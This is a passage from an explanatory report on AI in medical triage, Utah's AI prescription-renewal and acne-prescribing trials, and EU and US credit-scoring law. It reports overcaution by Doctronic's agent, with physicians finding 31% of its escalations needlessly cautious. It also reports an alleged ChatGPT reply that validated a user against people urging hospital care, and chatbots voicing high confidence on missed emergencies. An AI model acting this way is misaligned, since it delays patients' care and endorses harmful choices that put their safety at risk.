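This criticism further weakens the 52% figure, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't clear that product. They also relied on one physician who reviewed a small sample, whereas three physicians had set the original triage levels from published guidelines. The effect of format also went in both directions. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 one-letter answers and in all 25 free ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they dropped the claim after the larger experiment.

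Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a one-letter answer leaves out hedged advice, but they expect real patients to fare worse than their vignettes because people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real patient can also answer follow-up questions. Both points matter for conditional advice, which made up about 60% of the free answers. Advice to go to hospital if ketones are high may work for a patient who has a ketone meter and uses it, but less well for one who feels too ill to get up.

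Tests of other and later models give mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the lower rates don't prove that the models improved. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence in each answer. They rated it high 95.6% of the time, including on all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

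### A tool that advises a nurse

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied a different use of AI in three emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Their tool is a conventional statistical model, not a chatbot. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chances of three outcomes: critical care (which includes death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For other patients, the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, then decides which level to assign.

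Taylor's team compared about 175,000 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted the tool. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, so the share at the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Nurses put fewer patients in the urgent group but identified more of those who went on to need critical care. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article on the study, reports that high-acuity patients moved on to critical care more than two hours sooner. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

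A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change of season or staffing, though the estimate of 16 minutes adjusts for some of them. The study also stopped following patients when they left the emergency department, so it doesn't show whether fewer of them died.

Its findings on overrides are harder to interpret. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, and nurses who often disagreed did worse. Because a nurse's triage level differs from the tool's only when she overrides it, overrides seem to have improved triage among the nurses who made few of them and worsened it among those who made many. These results don't justify pressing nurses to agree more often, which could discourage the overrides that helped. Taylor's team points out that the nurses with high agreement may simply have been better clinicians, who could tell when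 the tool was right.

epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues that gives less support to keeping a nurse involved. Triage nurses and a model predicted which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses identified 64.8% of admissions and the model 70.8%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve on the model alone. But predicting admission is different from spotting an emergency. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe before anyone has entered it in the record, and can repeat a measurement that looks wrong.

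But these checks take time. The three departments handled 9.6% more visits after they adopted the tool, without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues estimate that this added $12.6 million to the operating margin if most costs are fixed, as hospital managers usually assume, or $0.9 million if each visit costs the same. Levin and two co-authors work for Danaher Diagnostics. Hospitals that want this gain have a reason to keep patients moving, which could leave nurses less time to question a recommendation. Other hospitals are adopting similar tools. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health piloted one, KATE AI, in two of its five emergency departments and is extending it to the other three.

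### Twenty emergencies among 1,000 patients

Any triage system that sends suspected emergencies to a person must trade missed emergencies against false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to an AI system and 20 have a true emergency. The system refers suspected emergencies to a nurse, who spends ten minutes on each. The table shows three possible settings, with invented rates.

| Share of emergencies caught | Share of other patients referred | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total referred | Nurse hours |
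|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 80% | 10% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 114 | 19 |
| 95% | 30% | 19 | 1 | 294 | 313 | 52 |

Each additional emergency takes more referrals to find at the higher settings. Moving from the 50% setting to the 80% setting adds 84 referrals and catches six more emergencies, or 14 referrals for each. Moving from 80% to 95% adds 199 referrals and catches three more, or about 66 for each. By the rule behind the escalation threshold, the 95% setting is worthwhile if missing an emergency is at least 66 times as bad as carrying out one assessment, which is almost certainly true when the patient may die.

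That calculation assumes 52 hours of nursing time are available. If they aren't, the 19 patients with real emergencies wait in a queue with 294 false alarms, and the delay may harm them as much as a lower triage level would have. If the nurse wrongly sends home one in ten of the emergencies that reach her, the system finds about 17 of the 20. Her error rate may rise when 94% of the alarms are false, because people tend to take alarms less seriously when they see many false ones.

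A high false-alarm rate is realistic. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared an electronic symptom checker with nurses on 877 cases and found that the checker had a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%. At those rates, the system in the example would catch about 13 of the 20 emergencies and raise about 302 false alarms. The comparison is loose because the nurses judged 344 of the 877 cases to be urgent, a much broader group than the emergencies in the example.

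Changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate system can reduce both. A system that caught 95% of emergencies and referred 10% of other patients would refer 117 people instead of 313. The emergency departments in Taylor's study seem to have improved in this way, since nurses placed fewer patients at the urgent levels but identified more of the critically ill.

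A consumer chatbot may have no nurse to receive its referrals, so the patient has to travel to an emergency department and join its queue. The patient bears the consequences of a miss and shares those of a false alarm with the hospital. The developer chooses the setting but doesn't directly bear the consequences of either error, unless a court makes it pay.

### Who answers for a missed emergency

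Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice he received from ChatGPT in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that the chatbot dismissed his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as fairly minor, suggested that he rest in a recliner, and said his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. Some weeks later, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The lawsuit claims that one of his doctors blamed the clots on his immobility.

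OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Under its terms of service, users must accept that they rely on ChatGPT's outputs at their "sole risk". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told CBS News that such disclaimers can protect a company up to a point, but that a chatbot's own statements may eventually contradict them. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with a health product meant to advise people how soon to see a clinician.

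Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* lists negligence and strict products liability among the legal claims. Negligence requires proof that OpenAI was careless, while strict liability would make it pay for harm from a defective product even if it had been careful. If both claims fail, Winters bears the loss, although he had no way to inspect or adjust the system that advised him.

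In a hospital, the patient's family can at least find out who assigned the level. The nurse made the decision, the hospital employs her, and both owe the patient a duty of care. But the nurse could become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Suppose the tool recommends level 4 for a patient with early sepsis, and the nurse accepts it during a busy shift. Formally, she was free to choose another level. But other people set the probability at which the tool recommends level 2 and decided how many patients she would see in an hour. Thompson's remedy would make a named person responsible for that threshold and the misses it produces.

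Blame may also affect how nurses use the tool. If a nurse lowers the urgency against its recommendation and the patient dies, the record shows that she rejected a correct warning. If she accepts a recommendation that turns out to be too low, she can say that she followed the tool. A nurse who worries about blame therefore has a reason to accept recommendations that she suspects are too low. A hospital could reduce this effect by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as closely as it reviews overrides.

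### When only the patient can override

A person using a chatbot at home is free to override it and go to hospital, but usually has no way to know that its advice is wrong. The asthma patient in the Mount Sinai test would have had to recognise that his breathing was failing just after the chatbot had given him reasons to think otherwise. A triage nurse isn't ill herself, has seen many asthma attacks, and can watch the patient breathe.

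Friends and family can supply some of the missing judgement, but they have no formal part in the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports an allegation that Winters told the chatbot people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and that it replied that most people "simply don't understand". If the allegation is true, the people in his church were right, and the chatbot's reply made it easier for him to ignore them.

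Triage decisions are also harder to review afterward without a nurse. A hospital can compare the triage levels it assigned with what happened to the patients, at least until they leave, and adjust the tool's thresholds. If a chatbot user stays home and gets worse, the developer may never find out unless the user returns to the conversation or sues.

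## Utah's trial of AI systems that issue prescriptions

In Utah, an AI agent renews prescriptions for patients after questioning them online. Doctronic, the company that built it, began a trial with the state around the start of 2026. For now a physician must approve each renewal, but the plan is for the agent to send most of them straight to the pharmacy, whereas a triage tool only gives advice. The state has published its contract with Doctronic, which sets out when the agent must escalate and how quickly human review decreases.

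### A law the state agrees not to enforce

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah left its own law in place, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with an industry's regulator not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time. The office calls this regulatory mitigation and uses it to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

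Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed their contract in October 2025, although it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing would take no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the agent did only what the contract described. Either the office or Doctronic could end the contract at any time, and the ordinary rules would then apply again.

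This promise covers only the state regulator. Federal law still applies, although the Associated Press reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The contract also leaves patients free to sue Doctronic if the agent harms them.

### How the agent renews a prescription

The agent can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

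Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat and has no refills left. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The agent reads the label, checks that the name matches hers, and looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

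Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also asks about allergies and checks her other drugs for interactions. It then compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or escalates. It must escalate if it finds conflicting information or signs that the drug may be harming her, or if her case is too complex for the guidelines.

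The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But if the agent can't read the label or match the name, under the contract it tells the patient that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. This prevents a mistaken renewal, but a patient about to run out of a blood thinner then has to find a doctor herself.

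Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber when it renews a prescription, though a patient's own cardiologist may know better than anyone whether she should stay on apixaban. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell the prescriber. Doctronic does send the renewal to Surescripts, where the cardiologist's record system can find it. The cardiologist could still intervene, but only if the cardiologist or the patient noticed a reason to.

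### From reviewing every renewal to sampling them

The contract withdraws physicians from the work in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is a form of write staging, in which physicians review prescriptions before they are issued. In phase two, physicians review them afterwards, so a patient may already have collected the drug by the time a physician finds a mistake. The mistake may do less harm than it would with a new drug, because the patient has taken this one before.

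Press accounts differ on the size of phase one. Becker's reported in January that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the figure as 250 patients. The signed contract also specified 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since amended the contract so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

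The amendment makes the test stricter, since 250 renewals of allergy pills would show little about how the agent handles blood thinners. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will check about 2,250 renewals in total before all the groups leave phase one. But the amended rule counts prescriptions, and some patients renew two or three drugs, so a group could advance after checks on far fewer than 250 people.

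The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum score. Utah's contract with Legion Health, whose AI system renews psychiatric drugs, requires physician agreement on more than 98% of decisions for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Without a minimum score, the office must judge for itself whether Doctronic's agent is ready. Setting one has a drawback too, because reviewers who work for the company know what result it needs.

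### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

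| Agent's choice | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The six renewals in the second row matter most for safety. In phase two or three, they would have gone to the pharmacy before a physician could ask for anything. They weren't necessarily wrong, since a blood test might have shown that the drug was still suitable.

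A second physician reviewed these disputed renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Because the second physician saw only renewals that the first hadn't approved, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A more balanced test would also have sent some of the 66 undisputed renewals for a second opinion.

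The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects ordinary differences between physicians. But this doesn't show that the agent is as safe as a physician, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask the apixaban patient about a recent fall, the reviewer might not have known about it either. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected that agreement rates alone can't establish that the agent is safe to work independently.

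Stanford Law School noted in a March summary that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and it promises in its slides that outsiders will also validate the data Doctronic reports. Validation could catch errors in the company's figures, but the evaluators would need to follow what happened to patients to find renewals that both the agent and the physician got wrong.

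Unnecessary escalations like these nine take up physicians' time and may delay a patient's drugs. According to TechTarget, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the agent to approve more renewals. As in triage, making the agent escalate less often, with no other change, would probably also let through more renewals like the six that lacked information.

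The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. This seems hard to achieve by contract once routine review ends, because Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and even a few minutes of a physician's time could cost it more than that.

### What 250 uneventful cases can prove

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the agent and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside security testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

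A clean record over a few hundred cases is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose each renewal has the same chance, r, of causing a serious event, and that the events are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n renewals is then (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of serious events could be when none has occurred in n cases. The upper limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 250 renewals, that is 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 250 renewals without a serious event can't rule out a rate that high. If phase two added another 1,000 cases without one, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without a serious event.

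The same arithmetic applies to each group of drugs. With 250 uneventful renewals in each of nine groups, the limit is about 0.13% for the whole trial but still 1.2% for blood thinners, if they form one of the groups. The overall figure could hide a danger confined to a single group.

Even these limits overstate what phase one can prove. A physician approved each renewal, so a lack of harm is evidence about the agent and physician together. The state can also count only the events it hears about. If a patient taking apixaban goes to hospital with a bleed, the staff may not know that an AI system handled her last renewal.

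Random sampling in phase three can also miss rare, serious errors. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. If a dangerous renewal is sampled, the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake. Random sampling works better for common problems, such as a question the agent regularly fails to ask. To catch rare and serious errors, the state would do better to require review of every renewal of the riskiest drugs.

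### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill requires clinical judgement because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether new side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

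The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was already approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the agent's questions covered the points the board had raised. They described the board's role as advisory and complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the trial's data.

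The strongest part of this reply applies only to phase one. The board's objection matters most in the later phases, when renewals will reach patients before a physician has looked at them, and the present safeguards don't show whether it will be safe to remove them.

However, the board compares the agent with a careful physician who reassesses the patient at every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which followed on 6 May, describes ordinary practice as less careful. Clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests, including those of colleagues' patients, without looking closely at recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record when they can't reach the prescriber. The agent may well ask the apixaban patient more questions than a busy clinic would.

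Refills also affect whether patients see a doctor. According to Stanford Law School's summary, physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, so an easy online renewal may mean that nobody measures a patient's blood pressure that year. But some patients stop taking the drug when a prescription runs out. The office's memo cites an estimate that failure to take drugs as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Some of those patients presumably stopped for reasons that quicker renewals wouldn't change, such as side effects. At three months, the office had no robust evidence that the trial was improving anyone's health, because it had scheduled most measurements of health outcomes for later phases.

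Relations have since improved. The office and the board have set up a joint working group, which discusses new proposals before the state approves them.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

Surescripts shows the agent which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but it lacks much of a full medical record. The office's memo lists laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes as missing. Suppose a hospital doctor told the apixaban patient last week to stop taking the drug because of bleeding. Her prescription may still look active in Surescripts. The agent will ask about recent medical events, but she may have misunderstood the instruction or think it was temporary. The data are incomplete, but as with the loan applicant's wrong default, nothing in them gives the agent cause for doubt.

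The memo lists three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend these steps and note the reason if the patient declined. The third would change nothing. The office chose the second, partly because the strictest option would exclude many people the trial is meant to help. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

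The office also argued that a mandatory record would add little safety because the drug list already excludes the drugs for which recent tests matter most. This argument is weak, because the office says in the same memo that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and the contract's list includes metformin and several statins. The office also demands current laboratory values for blood thinners, and concedes that a patient's medical history is most informative in long-term treatment, which is the trial's whole purpose.

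Its new rules for individual drugs are stronger. The state removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list, and has also dropped butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. For the other drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the memo proposed these safeguards:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the agent must ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, recent use of drugs such as aspirin, and surgery. If the patient answers yes to any of these, it must escalate. She must also see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician must review her treatment twice a year after that.
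- The agent can't renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone on its own. Patients who take prednisone long term must see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient needs a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

A patient taking apixaban who reports unusual bruising is therefore referred to a physician, no matter how confident the agent is. The compulsory visits also cover patients who answer no to every question because they haven't noticed a problem that only a test would reveal, such as failing kidneys.

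### A waiver, a cap and a name on the prescription

The contract preserved patients' right to any legal remedy, but Doctronic tried to limit their claims through its terms of service. In its memo, the office identified a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under these terms, a patient who paid $4 a month could have claimed at most $200, even for a brain haemorrhage.

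The office wanted the malpractice waiver removed. For renewals, it also wanted the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship dropped. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which physicians can face malpractice claims. The office's FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI system or set aside their own funds to pay claims. Doctronic says it has such insurance.

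Insurance makes it more likely that money will be available, but a patient still has to prove that somebody was legally at fault. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company behind an AI system bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. In an ordinary malpractice case, the court compares a physician's conduct with what a competent physician would have done. For Doctronic's agent, a court would have to decide whether to apply that standard or to consider whether the company had tested and monitored the agent properly.

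Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician, which the FAQ presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. This is reasonable in phase one, because a physician approves the renewal, but in phase three the named physician may never see it. In the contract, the licensing division promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the agent, if they have no direct contact with the patient. That promise doesn't stop a patient from suing the physician. The arrangement could create one of Elish's moral crumple zones, because the physician's name would be on thousands of decisions made by someone else's software.

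Doctronic limited the state's exposure by agreeing to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from Doctronic's work under the contract. Yet the office decides when physicians stop checking renewals in advance, and its approval could contribute to a later injury. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands would be to name the official who makes that decision and have them publish the evidence for it.

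### A second trial, for acne

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a trial in Utah that gives an AI system more freedom, but over less dangerous drugs. Its app can issue a first prescription, so it has to assess a condition that no physician has diagnosed. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face at five angles and then picks a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from eight medicines, all applied to the skin. According to Nolla's chief executive, the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

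Nolla's first 100 patients get a prescription only after a physician has checked it. The next 400 don't have to wait, because physicians check their prescriptions afterwards, once a week. From then on, physicians check at least 10% each month. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the app and the physicians. The app must also not have missed any "hard stops", cases it must send to a physician at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

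Doctronic's results might not have passed this test. Its 91% agreement rate falls short, but the 97% rate that includes second opinions would be enough, so the outcome depends on whether a second opinion can cancel a disagreement. The comparison is rough, because the two systems do different work and the state may count agreement differently.

One hundred patients is also a small sample for this test. An app that physicians would agree with on 90% of prescriptions in the long run has about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100, but almost no chance of reaching 95% over 400 patients. The rule on hard stops is harder to interpret because few acne patients may need one. If only five of the first 100 did, an app that misses one such patient in four would have about a 24% chance of catching all five. Nolla could test this more thoroughly by giving the app several hundred invented patients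 who should all trigger a hard stop.

The state changed how it involves the medical board. Nolla met the board before its trial was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. That physician has less reason than a company employee to want the app to advance. Doctronic's trial would have benefited more from this arrangement than Nolla's, since a mistake with a blood thinner can be fatal.

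The state approved two other trials at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Both companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. If many of them go ahead, the office may not have enough time to scrutinise each one.

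Nolla's trial can run for a year, and the state can renew it for up to two more. Doctronic's agent was still in phase one after about seven months, and its first term ended in October 2026. Extensions require a decision by the office, according to its FAQ, which doesn't record whether the office has made one.

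## Credit scores, loan refusals and who made the decision

When a bank refuses a consumer a loan because of a credit agency's score, it can be unclear even which company made the decision. The agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a dispute of this kind in December 2023. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the first time the Court had interpreted the EU's rule on automated decisions.

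### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

That rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court reads the article as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

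A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore doesn't require a person to review each refusal in advance. If one of these exceptions applied, a European bank could let its agent refuse the van buyer, as long as she could then have a person review her case.

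In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

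The Court checked each condition in Article 22. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was easily met because SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Court held that the score significantly affected OQ because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces the score makes an automated decision.

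SCHUFA's position would have left a gap in the law. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The lender might owe it but couldn't supply it, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The Court avoided this gap by placing the duty on the agency, which had the information.

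The ruling didn't settle OQ's case. Once a score counts as an automated decision, the agency needs one of the exceptions to produce it lawfully. The Wiesbaden court thought only a German statute on scoring could supply one. It had serious doubts about that statute, which regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the statute provided a valid exception.

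### How much reliance is enough

The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with scores below the usual minimum. One approves ten and the other 250. The first bank looks much like the lenders in the SCHUFA case, even if an officer signs every refusal. Officers at the second evidently give weight to other evidence. The judgment leaves unclear where between these two approval rates a score stops counting as a decision.

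Counting approvals can also mislead, because careful officers who studied every file might still refuse 990 of the 1,000 if the scores were accurate. A bank could test how much officers rely on the score by having them decide a sample of applications without seeing it. If they approve many that they would have refused with the score, they rely on it heavily.

Under this test, whether a credit agency's score counts as a decision depends on how the agency's customers use it. An agency could therefore calculate two scores in the same way and make an automated decision about one applicant but not the other. It could ask its customers to consider other evidence, but it has little control over whether they do.

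An applicant may also need two people to put a mistake right. The Court said that a national law authorising automated scoring must let people obtain human intervention from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how someone's data are processed. For the score, the controller is the agency. An employee there could remove a stranger's default and recalculate the score, which a bank officer couldn't do, but only the bank could grant the loan. The Court didn't decide whether the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, so the judgment leaves open whether the bank must reopen the applicant's case when the score changes.

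The Court ruled only on a probability calculated by a credit agency, but its reasoning might also apply to a company whose agent reads applicants' documents and sends banks a recommendation that they nearly always follow. Such a company could say, as SCHUFA did, that its customers decide, and the banks would know even less about how it reached the recommendation.

### What the applicant must be told

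The Court had already decided who owes the applicant an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good.

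The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, because otherwise she can't effectively contest the result. The agency can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex. It also can't satisfy the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

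How useful this is depends on which change the agency describes. Suppose the van buyer needs a score of 600, and the stranger's default lowers her score by 90 points, from 640 to 550. The agency could tell her that she would have passed without the default. If an extra $600 of monthly income would add 50 points, it could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a higher income. The first explanation would lead her to the error, but if she received only the second, she would look for more work instead.

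The GDPR gives her some protection against this, because it separately lets her see the personal data the agency holds about her and check that it is correct. She could find the default there, but she would need to know to look.

An explanation can also be clear and false. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. Most applicants would understand little of this material, but nobody can verify a simple explanation without something like it.

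The Court offered a partial solution for information that a company claims is a trade secret or that includes other people's data. The company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The regulator or judge can then compare the explanation with the real calculation. A country can't adopt a general rule that trade secrets come first, as Austria had. The process is slow. An Austrian court had found against the agency in October 2019, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

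### Overrides without standards at Earnest

A right to human intervention helps an applicant only if the person who intervenes decides well. Massachusetts alleged that staff at Earnest, a private student lender, introduced further unfairness when they overrode the company's models. Earnest denied the allegations and settled before any court had ruled on them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

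The settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest made its decisions. Automated rules and models rejected some applicants early. A model then scored the others to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policy allowed only a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve exceptions. In practice, according to the state, ordinary underwriters (the staff who assess applications) could override both the decision and the interest rate until 2018.

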